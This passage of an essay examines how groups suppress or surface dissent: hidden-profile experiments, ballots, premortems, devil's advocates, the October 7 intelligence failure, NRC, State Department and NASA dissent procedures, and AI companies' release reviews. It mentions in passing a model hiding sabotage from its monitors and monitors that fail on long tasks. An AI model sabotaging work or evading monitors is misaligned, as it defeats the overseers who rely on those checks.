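These beliefs helped explain silence that other known causes did not, although the surveys relied on people's own accounts of when they kept quiet. According to a passage quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, people sometimes feel that speaking up would be wrong or out of place, rather than feeling a sharp fear. So a manager who has never punished anybody can still have a silent team, and promising that the door is always open won't do much to change that.

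The belief that people need solid data before they speak up probably does the most harm in a safety review. An engineer who built a monitoring system may suspect that it fails on very long tasks but not have run an experiment to check. That suspicion would be very useful to the people deciding, but the engineer is likely to keep it private.

### Hidden profiles

Groups also lose information when nobody is holding anything back. The psychologists Stasser and Titus showed this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), with an experiment that others have repeated many times. They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight points in his favour, B and C had four each, and each of the three had four against.

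In 18 groups every member read everything, and 83% of those groups chose candidate A. In the other 38 groups, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, and no two members had the same two. The members of each group still knew everything about A between them, but only 18% of these groups chose him. Discussion made things worse in the groups where the researchers had tilted the information towards candidate B. In those groups, 61% of members preferred B before the discussion and 75% afterwards. The researchers had told all the students that other members of their group might have different facts.

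In this situation, now called a *hidden profile*, people can identify the best option only by combining facts that they hold separately. Stasser and Titus gave two reasons for the failure. People mostly bring up facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact has more chances to come up when more people know it. If each person who knows a fact has a 30% chance of mentioning it, a fact that four people know comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30% for a fact that only one person knows.

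Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 such studies, covering more than 3,000 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups facing a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had the full information. They did better when they mentioned a larger share of the facts that only one member held. It made no difference whether they met in person or talked through computers, so moving a review meeting into a chat channel probably won't help by itself. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, group members had a shared financial interest in choosing well, and most groups still picked the worse option.

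### What real disagreement adds

In Stasser and Titus's study, 12% of the groups whose members disagreed at the start found the best candidate, against 24% of the others, though Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help. Few people followed this up for two decades. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues ran a cleaner test in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (2006). Groups of three students had to hire an airline pilot from four applicants, one of whom was clearly the best once the group pooled its facts. The researchers first asked each student privately whom they preferred, then used the answers to form the groups.

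When all three members started out preferring the same wrong applicant, 2 of 28 groups (7%) chose the right one. When members disagreed but all preferred wrong applicants, 12 of 46 groups (26%) did. When members disagreed and one of them favoured the right applicant, 26 of 42 groups (62%) did. All 19 groups with full information chose the right applicant.

The middle figure is surprising because it means that a mistaken dissenter can still improve a decision. Divided groups talked for 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. In one of the groups that agreed, the members compared preferences, saw that they matched, and stopped without mentioning any facts.

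The 62% figure deserves more caution because the researchers could not randomly assign which students favoured the right applicant. Those students may have been better judges than the rest. But the practical advice doesn't depend on that figure. A chair should find out who disagrees before the meeting and make sure those people attend.

### Written judgements before any discussion

The simplest way to find out whether reviewers disagree is to ask each one separately, as Schulz-Hardt and colleagues did. Each reviewer gets the evidence and has a few days to write down the strongest reason against the proposal, any relevant fact that colleagues may not know, and a verdict. The chair then opens all the answers at once.

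A made-up example shows how much a written ballot could help. Two of the twelve people reviewing a model before its release have noticed the same flaw in a safety test. Each would independently raise it with probability 0.3 in a meeting and 0.8 on a written ballot. The chance that at least one of them raises it is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51% in the meeting and 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% on the ballot.

The multiplication assumes that the two reviewers act independently, so that whether one speaks up is unrelated to whether the other does. Real colleagues may report to the same manager, or may both have heard the chief executive praise the model that morning. They then tend to speak or stay silent together, and the second reviewer adds less than they would if the two were independent.

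| How the two reviewers behave | Raised in the meeting | Raised on the ballot | Both raise it in the meeting | Both raise it on the ballot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 51% | 96% | 9% | 64% |
| Partly together (correlation 0.5) | 41% | 88% | 20% | 72% |
| Always together | 30% | 80% | 30% | 80% |

The ballot does better in every row, but if the form has no question about that test, both reviewers become less likely to mention the flaw. In a meeting, the 0.3 can also fall if each reviewer assumes the other will mention the flaw.

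The last two columns matter because one person speaking up often isn't enough. Stasser and Titus noticed that all seven groups that found the best candidate from scattered information happened to include at least two members who favoured him from the start. If the two reviewers act independently, both raise the flaw in 9% of meetings and on 64% of ballots.

Ballots take each reviewer an hour or two, and they bring in mistaken worries along with sound ones. If each of the other ten reviewers writes down one groundless concern with probability 0.2, the chair has two to deal with on average. Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found in *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions* (2010) that people who learn early what their colleagues prefer pay less attention to the facts. People also judge new facts by how well they fit the preference they arrived with. So it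 makes sense for the chair to circulate reasons and concerns first, and verdicts later or not at all. Asking people to gather their thoughts beforehand seems to help. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* lists it among the things that make people more likely to mention facts only they know.

A ballot has become a formality when it arrives with a draft announcement, or when the form has a "no concerns" box that nearly everyone ticks. A chair who gets twelve blank forms about a difficult decision should suspect that the form is discouraging disagreement.

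### The leader speaks last

Once the discussion starts, the person who will decide holds back their own view until everyone else has given theirs, so as not to influence them. Some military courts have traditionally had the most junior officer vote first for the same reason. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy went further and stayed away from some of his advisers' meetings.

Having leaders wait to give their view takes little beyond a longer discussion and some self-control. The evidence for it is indirect. The experiments on directive leaders that Esser reviewed mostly support it, but they varied the leader's whole manner, not just the order of speaking. When James Larson, Caryn Christensen and colleagues studied medical teams in 1996, they found that as a discussion went on, the senior doctors in charge increasingly repeated facts that only one member had known, which kept those facts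 in the discussion. A leader who stays silent altogether can't do this, so the rule should be that leaders hold back their conclusions but remain free to ask questions.

Speaking last achieves little if staff already know what the leader thinks. They can infer it from a launch date in the shared calendar or a bonus that depends on shipping. If a chief executive listens politely for an hour and then announces the decision the schedule was based on, staff learn that their views don't count.

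### The premortem

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the *premortem* in the Harvard Business Review in 2007. The chair asks the team to imagine that it is a year after the release and the release has gone badly wrong. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down possible reasons. They then take turns reading out one reason each until nobody has any left, and the team decides which ones to act on.

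The method gets around two of the beliefs that Detert and Edmondson found. People don't need solid data to explain an imaginary disaster, and they don't embarrass the boss by pointing out faults the boss has just asked for. *Guiding Effective Group Decision-Making Strategies*, a guide from the consultancy The Decision Lab, recommends ten-minute premortems. Following up the answers takes much longer.

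The evidence for the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and explains why, is weaker than its reputation suggests. Popular accounts often credit it with a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify why things will go wrong. The figure goes back to a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, who compared how people explain events they take as certain with how they explain events that might or might not happen. People gave more reasons for the certain events, but the researchers did not check whether the reasons were right. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the method more directly in 2010. They had 178 people assess a plan for a flu epidemic, and confidence in the plan fell further after a premortem than after a general critique or a list of drawbacks. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before,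 and the experiment could not show whether they were. A premortem is still a reasonable bet for a team that has spent months building what it is reviewing.

A premortem becomes a formality when the imagined failure is vague. If the chair says only that "the model caused harm", people will repeat the risks already in the risk report. The chair would do better to ask them to imagine that an outside researcher has just shown the model hiding sabotage from its monitors, and that the company had evidence of this before the release.

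### Devil's advocates

If a chair collects ballots and finds that everybody agrees, the chair can appoint a devil's advocate to study the proposal and present the best case against it to the group. This takes a capable person several days and can strain relations.

Researchers disagree about whether asking for dissent improves decisions, mainly because they have compared it with different things. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, as De Dreu and Weingart (2003) summarise it, found that people who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who didn't. In *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989) studied fast-rising middle managers, who are more like the people in a safety review than students are. They reported better decisions from groups that argued in a structured way than from groups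 that sought consensus. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams with a devil's advocate did better than teams in free discussion. They also had more personal conflict, which could make the chosen option harder to carry out, and the gain may shrink when the best option is harder to see.

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth compared devil's advocates with people who really disagree. In one experiment, described in Spirituality & Health's *How to make the best decisions* (2018), participants exchanged views on how much compensation to award in a legal case. The other people's messages were scripted. Each participant learned that two others agreed with her on a low sum, and some also heard from a third person who argued for a high sum. In one version this was presented as his real opinion, and in another the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate, but his arguments were word for word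 the same. When participants then listed their thoughts about the case, those who had heard the devil's advocate mostly came up with more support for their existing view, while those who had heard real dissent considered both sides.

The original study left open what the devil's advocate privately believed. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a real dissenter with three kinds of advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose view nobody knew. It also measured the number and quality of the solutions people produced. The real dissenter did better than all three advocates, including the one who believed what he had been told to argue. In a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that you can't properly argue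 with someone who is pretending.

The two sets of results are consistent. A devil's advocate is better than no opposition, and a real dissenter is better still. Nemeth's experiments measured people's thinking and ideas, not whether groups made the right decision, so the size of the gap between a real dissenter and a devil's advocate in an actual review is unknown. The order of steps for a chair is still fairly clear. The chair can use the ballots to look for someone who actually objects, ask that person to make the case, and appoint an advocate only if there is no such person.

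George Ball's position in Johnson's government shows how the role of in-house dissenter usually loses its effect. Colleagues come to expect the dissenter's objections and feel thorough for having heard them.

### Israel's devil's advocate unit

Israel has the best-known permanent version. After Egypt and Syria attacked it by surprise in 1973, a commission of inquiry recommended an office within military intelligence to challenge the prevailing assessment. The army calls it Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely".

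In September 2023 the prevailing assessment was that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. The head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, partly because Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations. According to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*, he sent this warning to senior military and political decision-makers on 21 and 26 September, spoke about it at an annual assessment session on the 26th, and repeated it the next day in front of the head of military intelligence. Ten days later Hamas attacked and killed about 1,200 people.

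The Israeli army has investigated its own failures in the October 7 attack, but Israel still had no independent state commission of inquiry in October 2026, when a retired intelligence officer called for one in JNS's *I was caught by surprise on Oct. 7*. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reported that the chief of staff had never heard of "Jericho Wall", a captured Hamas plan for the assault. Military intelligence's own inquiry pointed to groupthink, according to a summary in Ynetnews' *Military Intelligence Directorate*. Hanauer and Connell, who give the fullest account of the unit meant to test intelligence assessments, report that by 2023 it had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists, too few to cover all the threats Israel faced. But they doubt that more staff would have helped, because senior leaders were unwilling to believe anything that contradicted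 their view of Hamas.

That may be too fatalistic, because the unit's designers could have reduced a problem that the role creates. Suppose leaders put the chance of an attack at 2%. If the unit would argue for an attack 90% of the time whether or not one was coming, its warning carries no information, and the estimate should stay at 2%. If it argued that way 90% of the time before an attack but only 10% of the time otherwise, the same warning should raise the estimate to about 16%. Readers therefore learn to ignore an office whose job is always to take the other side, even when its head means every word, as this one apparently did. An advocate who often reports finding no good case against a proposal will be easier to believe when there is one.

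There was a hidden profile here too, because nobody had put the critic with the best access together with the best evidence. The sentries had seen people with maps examining the fence. A sergeant in signals intelligence had written that Hamas had practised the Jericho Wall plan and was ready to use it, and a lieutenant colonel replied that it sounded imaginary. The devil's advocate had access to the top, but his published argument rests on regional politics and mentions none of this evidence. A former head of the unit, cited in The Cipher Brief's *One year later lessons from Israel's October 7 intelligence failures*, says that a strategic warning has to draw on all sources to be credible.

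People disagree about how much dissent there was to find. Uri Bar-Joseph, a historian of the 1973 war, says in Ynet's *בין שני מחדלים* that many voices in military intelligence gave warning in 1973 and its head ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. He thinks Israel had learned the lessons of 1973 mainly in a ceremonial way. In *50 years and one day* (Milshtein, 2026), Michael Milshtein, a former intelligence officer, likewise lists groupthink among the patterns that came back. Hanauer and Connell put more weight on the juniors who did speak up. Both could be right, since the analysts who wrote the assessments and the sentries who watched the fence were different people. Either way, the army does not seem to have learned enough from the threat of a court martial. Gordon and Rubinstein (2026) reported in *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report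 warns* that in August 2026 soldiers and lookouts told the October Council, which represents victims' families and survivors, that people were still afraid to raise warnings.

### Red teams

A red team is like a devil's advocate, but it has several members and tries to break the plan instead of arguing against it. In intelligence work, its members plan as the adversary would. At an AI company, the term usually means people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. A red team for a release decision would instead attack the company's argument that the release is safe. It would look for a test result that refutes the argument, or a safeguard whose failure would cause the others to fail.

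This is the most demanding method on the list. It takes skilled people weeks, often people who would otherwise be building safeguards, and they need full access to the evidence. Hanauer and Connell recommend it and cite a study by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that intelligence reports whose analysts had used structured methods of this kind covered a broader range of possible outcomes than others did. That doesn't show whether the reports were more often right.

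Organisers can ruin a red team by controlling what it may do. In 2002 the American military held a huge war game, Millennium Challenge, in which a retired Marine general, Paul Van Riper, commanded the enemy side. His forces sank much of the American fleet early on. The organisers restored the ships and restricted his tactics, and he gave up the command in protest. An AI company would be doing something similar if it let a red team report flaws for engineers to patch but didn't let it question whether the model was ready at all.

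### A named slot for objections

The last chance to object comes just before the decision. The agenda has a fixed item for objections, and a named person collects them beforehand and presents them, including those from people who would rather not speak. The chair then asks each person at the table for the strongest reason against going ahead.

Asking people by name matters because a general invitation mostly produces silence. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed on the eve of the Challenger launch, and the engineers who disagreed said nothing. Someone who answers that question has to embarrass the boss in public, often without solid data, which breaks two of the five rules. It also helps if one person disagrees first. Nemeth points out in the same interview that in the classic conformity experiments, a majority's power comes from its unanimity, and a single challenger frees others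 to speak even when the challenger is wrong.

Setting aside a slot for disagreement before a decision takes perhaps fifteen minutes. No good experiment seems to have tested the slot on its own, so the case for it rests on conformity research and on meetings where its absence did harm. The chair also has to keep the discussion calm, because De Dreu and Weingart note that the benefit of early disagreement fades quickly as the conflict becomes more intense. The slot has become a formality if it comes after the agenda item on launch publicity, or if the minutes record "no objections" in the same words every time.

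### From students to expert teams

Most of the numbers above come from students who had never met and were choosing between invented people for a small payment or course credit. But the effect Stasser and Titus found also appears among professionals. Larson, Christensen and colleagues showed each member of a three-person medical team a different version of a recorded patient interview. Facts that all three members had seen came up in discussion earlier and more often than facts that only one had seen.

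Other differences between these experiments and AI companies could make sharing information easier or harder. Experts usually know who specialises in what, and PsyBlog lists knowing each other's expertise among the things that help people share. An AI safety team with one biologist and one security specialist knows to ask the biologist about viruses, but it may also defer to that person too readily. The students had no careers at stake, so these experiments measure how groups lose information when nobody is afraid. Fear would add to that loss. The experimenters also told Schulz-Hardt's students that one applicant was clearly the best and that the group's task was to find him. Nobody tells a release committee that there is a flaw to find, so it may stop looking sooner.

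Expert teams probably follow the same pattern, in which people share too little, early agreement makes this worse, and real disagreement helps, but the percentages almost certainly differ. A company can roughly estimate its own figures by counting, at each review, how many of the concerns on the ballots also came up in the meeting without prompting. This would miss concerns that people never wrote down, but after a dozen releases it would be a better guide than the figures of 0.3 and 0.8.

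## Formal dissent procedures that require an answer

A chair can collect every objection before a decision and still ignore them all. Some American public bodies have tried to prevent this by requiring a particular official to answer each serious objection and by keeping a record of the case. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the State Department and NASA have well-documented procedures of this kind. These procedures cover disagreements over judgement, and the NRC and the State Department handle suspected fraud or misconduct through other channels.

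### Two procedures at the nuclear regulator

The NRC licenses and inspects nuclear power plants. Before the NRC issues a document, the staff who worked on it sign to show that they concur. Ten inspectors and supervisors reviewed one report on a plant in South Carolina, according to *Fission Stories #194*, a blog post by the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticizes the NRC. A reviewer who disagrees can refuse to sign and start the *non-concurrence process* by writing the objection on a form. A supervisor adds comments, and the manager responsible for the document replies on the same form before issuing the document.

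Once the NRC has settled its position, an employee or contractor who disagrees can file a *differing professional opinion*. The NRC (2023) laid out the steps in a directive:

1. The employee normally talks to a manager first, then files a written statement. It explains the disputed position, the employee's own view, the likely consequences if the NRC rejects that view, and some alternatives. The employee can also name people who would make good judges.
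2. A programme manager screens the filing within ten working days. The manager turns away matters that another procedure covers, and matters that the NRC has already considered unless there is significant new information. The manager may then take ten more days to look for a settlement.
3. If that fails, the NRC has ten days to appoint a panel, normally of three people, one of them from the employee's list. The chair usually comes from another office, and as far as possible nobody on the panel helped to form the disputed position. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with the employee and has 75 days to report. It should ignore the employee's qualifications and motives.
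4. The head of the office that issued the disputed document then has 30 days to decide and give reasons. The panel's advice isn't binding.
5. An employee, but not a contractor, has 15 days to appeal to the NRC's executive director, or to the commissioners if the office reports to them. The goal for an answer is 77 working days, and the answer is final.

Steps 2 to 4 add up to 135 working days, or more than six months. Employees may work on their case during office hours, but they must carry out any tasks that follow from the decision even if they still disagree. The NRC doesn't accept anonymous filings under this procedure, though a manager can file on behalf of someone who wants to stay anonymous.

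In March 2026 the NRC sharply cut these times. It now aims to finish a differing professional opinion in 11 to 21 working days and a non-concurrence in 11 to 15, down from 59 (Nuclear News, *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program*, 2026). Two trial non-concurrences took 7.5 days on average. Congress had told the NRC to keep dissent's effect on its schedules in proportion to the dissent's safety significance. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), which promotes advanced nuclear power, had made a similar case after a workshop with former commissioners and staff. The NRC's executive director, Mike King, told Nuclear News that many of the disputes were not very significant for safety and that it made no sense to spend years on them.

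Part of the saving comes from letting the people assigned to a case work on nothing else, which seems clearly good. The NRC also uses a new screening tool to rank objections by safety significance, and gives the higher-ranked ones more resources. That is riskier, because the dispute is often about how much an issue matters for safety. Columbia's managers would have ranked the foam strike low, since they had decided that foam was a repair problem.

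### An inspector's case at Diablo Canyon

Michael Peck was the NRC's senior resident inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant on the Californian coast. In 2011 the plant's owner sent the NRC a new study of nearby earthquake faults. Peck concluded that three of them could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that the owner had not shown essential equipment would survive. In early 2012 he refused to concur with an inspection report, but the NRC kept its position. In July 2013 he filed a differing professional opinion.

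The head of the NRC's reactor office decided against Peck in May 2014, reasoning that the plant could withstand the shaking because engineers had already assessed it against a stronger earthquake on another fault. Peck appealed. The Associated Press obtained his filing that August, and the NRC's executive director rejected the appeal in September.

Peck lost at every stage, and the process took more than two and a half years from his first refusal to sign. But unlike most overruled critics, he received a reasoned answer from two senior officials, and the NRC published the case file, so outsiders could compare his argument with the agency's. The environmental group Friends of the Earth used his argument in a petition. His case also shows why the procedure needed to be faster, because if he had been right, the plant would have operated outside its licence the whole time.

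### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department's Dissent Channel grew out of the Vietnam War. In February 1971 the department told its officers that they could submit a dissenting statement, but did not specify who should read it. It issued instructions in November, and the chair of the Open Forum, a group of younger officers, objected that the instructions did not oblige anybody to act. In April 1972 the department created the channel in its lasting form and made the Policy Planning Staff, the Secretary of State's own strategy office, responsible for replying. *The State Department Dissent Channel*, by Sara Berndt, a historian at the department, and Holly Holzer, a diplomat who once oversaw the channel, tells this history.

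The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of its manual, allows any US citizen employee to write in dissent on substantive foreign policy and promises "serious, high-level review and response." According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), which briefs members of Congress, the Policy Planning Staff acknowledges a message within two working days and replies within 30 to 60 working days. There is no panel, and the reply comes from the Secretary's own staff.

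The July 2021 cable from Kabul is the best-known recent message. On 13 July, 23 Americans at the embassy warned Secretary of State Antony Blinken that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left at the end of August. They urged him to speed up the evacuation of Afghans who had worked for the United States and to begin flights by 1 August, the Wall Street Journal reported that summer. The White House announced evacuation flights the next day, too soon for the cable to have been the cause. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August.

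Thirty working days from 13 July would have been 24 August, so a reply on the normal schedule could have come after Kabul fell. Blinken read the cable well before that. He told senators in September that he had factored what he "read and heard" into his thinking and actions. This may well be true, but outsiders could not check because the cable was secret. In 2023 the House Foreign Affairs Committee subpoenaed the cable. Blinken refused to hand it over, arguing that diplomats would stop writing candidly, but he eventually let the committee's two leaders read it with the signatories' names removed.

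The State Department's manual also has a rule for disagreement before a decision. When offices can't agree on a proposal, staff must set out the differences in a memorandum that accompanies it to the senior official who decides. This rule should prevent silences like Rusk's about Bowles's objection to the Bay of Pigs landing. In August 2026 the department was still telling staff that they could use the Dissent Channel "without fear of pressure or penalty". But since April 2025 it has marked the manual's sections on the Open Forum and the Policy Planning Staff as under review, so the written duties of the office that should reply to dissent are unsettled.

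### NASA's formal dissent

NASA adopted its procedure in response to the Columbia board's findings (NASA, 2013). Saying "I can live with it" or "the other alternative is better" does not count as dissent, according to the training slides in NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*. The disagreement must rest on a sound rationale and be important enough for higher management to decide, and the person must ask for the formal process. NASA renamed this kind of disagreement *Formal Dissent* in 2020.

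In NASA's formal dissent process, the two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations, and present them to the next level of management. If the dissenter does not accept the decision, the dispute can go up level by level to the Administrator, the head of the agency.

NASA also has engineering, safety and medical specialists, known as *technical authorities*, who report up a separate chain of command from the managers who run a mission. A dispute between the two groups goes up both chains, as NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains. Project managers have schedules and budgets to meet, so NASA doesn't leave it to them alone to judge an engineer's objection. According to a NASA presentation (2023), the technical authorities are also responsible for guiding a formal dissent through the process.

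NASA already used a similar process in June 2006, when it reviewed the second shuttle flight after Columbia. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, recorded themselves as "no-go" because foam might come off a part of the fuel tank that engineers had not yet redesigned. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and publicly explained that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged, and that a delay would put pressure on later launches. The two men did not appeal, because they agreed that the risk was mainly to the vehicle. The shuttle flew safely, though one safe flight is only weak evidence that the risk was worth taking.

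Unlike the officials who approved Challenger, Griffin knew exactly who disagreed and why, and he had to defend his choice.

### The procedures side by side

| | NRC non-concurrence | NRC differing professional opinion | State Department Dissent Channel | NASA Formal Dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Employees who wrote or reviewed the draft | Employees and contractors | US citizen employees | People working on the project or programme |
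| Who judges | Manager responsible for the document | Head of the responsible office, after a panel's advice | Policy Planning Staff replies for the Secretary | Next level of management, up to the Administrator |
| Does the dissenter help choose the judges? | No | Yes, usually one of three panel members | No | No |
| Deadline | 11–15 working days (formerly took 59) | 11–21 working days (formerly 135) | 2 working days to acknowledge, 30–60 to reply | "Timely", with no fixed number of days |
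| Record | Objection and reply on one form | Full case file, which the NRC keeps for 30 years | Message and reply in classified files | Positions and decision in the project's records |
| Publicity | NRC has published some cases | If management agrees after the case closes | Secret, though the department has released some old messages | Not routine |
| Protection | NRC policy forbids reprisal | Discipline for reprisal; routes to the inspector general and an outside office | Policy promises no penalty | Policy promises no retribution |

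### Whether formal dissent changes decisions

People rarely use these procedures. The NRC makes thousands of decisions a year, and staff take about ten or fewer into either formal process. Even between 2007 and 2019, they never filed more than 25 non-concurrences in a year, judging by an NRC chart. Berndt and Holzer count 404 dissent messages in the State Department's retired files from 1972 to 2017, an average of almost nine a year, with a high of 33 in 1977.

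None of the three bodies seems to publish how many of these cases changed a decision. Most outside observers think the number is small. *Stifling Dissent*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, compared the dissent channels of several agencies and found few public success stories. The Congressional Research Service also noted that Dissent Channel messages may rarely affect policy. The most prominent messages clearly did not. In April 1971, diplomats in Dhaka protested against killings by Pakistan's army, which they called genocide. President Nixon kept his policy, and Archer Blood, the consul who had authorised the message, soon lost his post. In 2016, 51 officials called for air strikes on the Syrian government, without success. In January 2017, about a thousand signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban, and his press secretary said they should get with the programme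 or go.

Some critics go further and argue that such channels exist to absorb protest. In *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (Alicia Patterson Foundation), the journalist Kai Bird recalls a 1971 suggestion in the New York Times that the Dissent Channel was meant to stop leaks. Fifty junior officers had recently protested against the invasion of Cambodia in a letter that leaked, and Nixon had wanted them fired. Thirteen years after the channel began, Bird thought it was dying. The Nixon administration also promoted it to reporters as giving ordinary diplomats more influence, which The Foreign Service Journal (2011) called a distortion. On this view, the channel was a larger version of what James Thomson called the domestication of dissenters.

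Berndt and Holzer reply that dissent messages have led to policy reviews, changed timetables and brought dissenters into meetings with the Secretary, and that some influenced how leaders thought about the same problem years later. This is plausible, but both have worked for the department, and the recent messages they rely on are classified. NASA's slides also mention many examples of dissenting opinions leading to improvements.

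A better reason to doubt the pessimists is that the published cases leave out many of the successes. Under the NRC's 2023 directive, an employee who reaches a settlement during screening withdraws the filing. The NRC keeps the files of withdrawn cases internal and does not post them even on its internal website. So an objection that persuades a manager in the first few weeks leaves almost no visible record, while one that is rejected at every stage, like Peck's, produces a long public file.

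Formal cases alone are weak evidence of how a company responds to dissent. Suppose staff raise 100 serious objections in a year. Managers accept 50 in conversation, employees drop 40, and 10 become formal cases, of which one succeeds. The formal success rate is 10%, though management changed course 51 times. The formal record would be the same if managers had accepted no objections informally and frightened employees had dropped 90.

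To tell these two organisations apart, someone has to ask the people who never filed. One survey of NRC staff, which the Union of Concerned Scientists discussed in 2015, found 69% willing to use the two formal procedures. Nearly a third were unwilling or unsure, in an agency where technical disagreement is part of the job. A State Department officer who questioned consular rules wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2015) that senior colleagues visibly tensed, and that colleagues there saw dissenters as suspect.

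Fear of reprisal probably accounts for part of this. The NRC studied reprisal and its chilling effect in 2018 and used the findings when it revised the directive. The inspector general can give the programme's managers the number of reprisal complaints and tell them how many of them investigators confirmed. Publishing those figures each year would reassure staff more than another promise would, even if some figures were embarrassing.

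A formal procedure probably won't often reverse a decision that a leader has already made for political or commercial reasons. It is more likely to help in technical disputes and when a manager would rather fix a draft than defend it in writing.

### Choices for an organisation that wants such a procedure

An organisation has to choose whether people can object before a decision, after it, or both. An objection to a draft is easy to accept, but the reviewer has to work quickly and may face a manager who is about to sign. Objections to a settled position can be investigated properly, but accepting one means admitting a mistake. The NRC allows both, so an employee whose objection to a draft fails can object again after the decision.

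This choice is urgent for AI companies because their release schedules can be short. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, only 19 working days after announcing that the model might have reached the Critical level. Under the NRC's old timetable, a differing professional opinion filed on the day of the announcement would have taken until February 2027. Under the new one, it could have finished a few days after the release, and a non-concurrence would have finished before it. A company can still choose a slower review if it accepts that the review will mostly affect safeguards and later models.

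Deciding who should judge a dissent is harder. The official responsible for the decision knows the subject and will have to deal with the consequences, but is judging their own work. The NRC's panel gives that official independent advice without taking the decision away. NASA's separate chain of command provides more independence, because the safety officer doesn't depend on the project manager for promotion. A separate chain costs more, though, and a small company may not have enough senior experts to staff it.

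Letting the dissenter pick one judge guarantees that somebody on the panel understands the argument, and makes it easier for the dissenter to accept a loss. The chosen judge might act as an advocate, but the risk is small because they hold only one of three seats on a panel that can't make the decision.

POGO distinguishes channels that make sure leaders know about a dissent from channels that investigate and resolve it. The second kind exists mostly for technical disputes. Objections to releasing an AI model often combine a technical dispute with a judgment about risk. A panel could settle whether a monitor catches sabotage as often as the company says. Executives have to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking, but a procedure can require them to give their reasons in writing, as Griffin did in 2006.

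Leaders may change their minds more easily in private, but if the channel is secret, outsiders can't tell whether anyone listened, as with the Kabul cable. The NRC compromises by keeping the papers confidential while the case is open, then asking the dissenter about publishing them. The weak point is that management has the final say on what to release, so it can withhold cases that reflect badly on it. A company could limit that power by having someone outside management approve each refusal to publish.

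Formal filings also require a lot from the dissenter. The NRC's form asks for references, consequences and alternatives, and NASA reserves its process for very important disputes. These hurdles keep out idle complaints, but they probably also keep out the engineer who only suspects that a monitor fails on long tasks. That engineer needs a quicker, less formal option, such as a two-line note that obliges someone else to test the monitor.

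## How AI companies weigh internal objections to a release

No large AI company appears to have published a formal dissent procedure like those at the NRC or NASA. The companies' safety frameworks cover tests and thresholds in detail, but they cover much less of what happens when an employee thinks a test or threshold is wrong. Readers can still work out from the frameworks where an objection would go, who could act on it and where it might get lost.

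### Anthropic

Most of the procedure in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, concerns the *risk report*, the company's written case that the risk from its models is acceptable. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Its experts write the draft, and the company then commits to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback on the report", especially on weak methods and gaps in the analysis. The report and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the decision. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. The feedback and their decision then go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in Anthropic and help choose its directors.

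This is the clearest written route for disagreement at any of the companies, and it would have prevented some of the failures described earlier, such as Rusk keeping Bowles's objection from Kennedy's advisers. But nobody has to reply to the people who gave the feedback. The policy also leaves open whether the board reads the feedback itself or a summary, and a summary by whoever wrote the report would tend to soften the criticism.

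When the case for going ahead rests heavily on what rivals would do anyway, the Trust has to approve the decision along with the board. Since April 2026, the Trust can also ask for an outside review of any risk report, so a trustee worried by an employee's comment can seek a second opinion without first persuading the chief executive.

Anthropic doesn't publish a risk report with each release. When it releases a much more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis of that model's risks, and the Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve the release. But the steps for gathering feedback and sending it to the board apply only to the risk report. For models that Anthropic starts using internally between reports, it promises to explain in the next report how it made the decision and whether it still looks reasonable, so an employee who objected in the first week might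 wait months for an explanation.

The July version also limited who sees all the evidence. Before, all staff with regular clearance were to get the full report. Now at least 200 employees get it and the rest get a lightly redacted copy, because the company is growing and some of the evidence is very sensitive. That is a reasonable precaution, but it also lets managers tell most of their own staff that they don't have all the facts, as companies tell outside critics.

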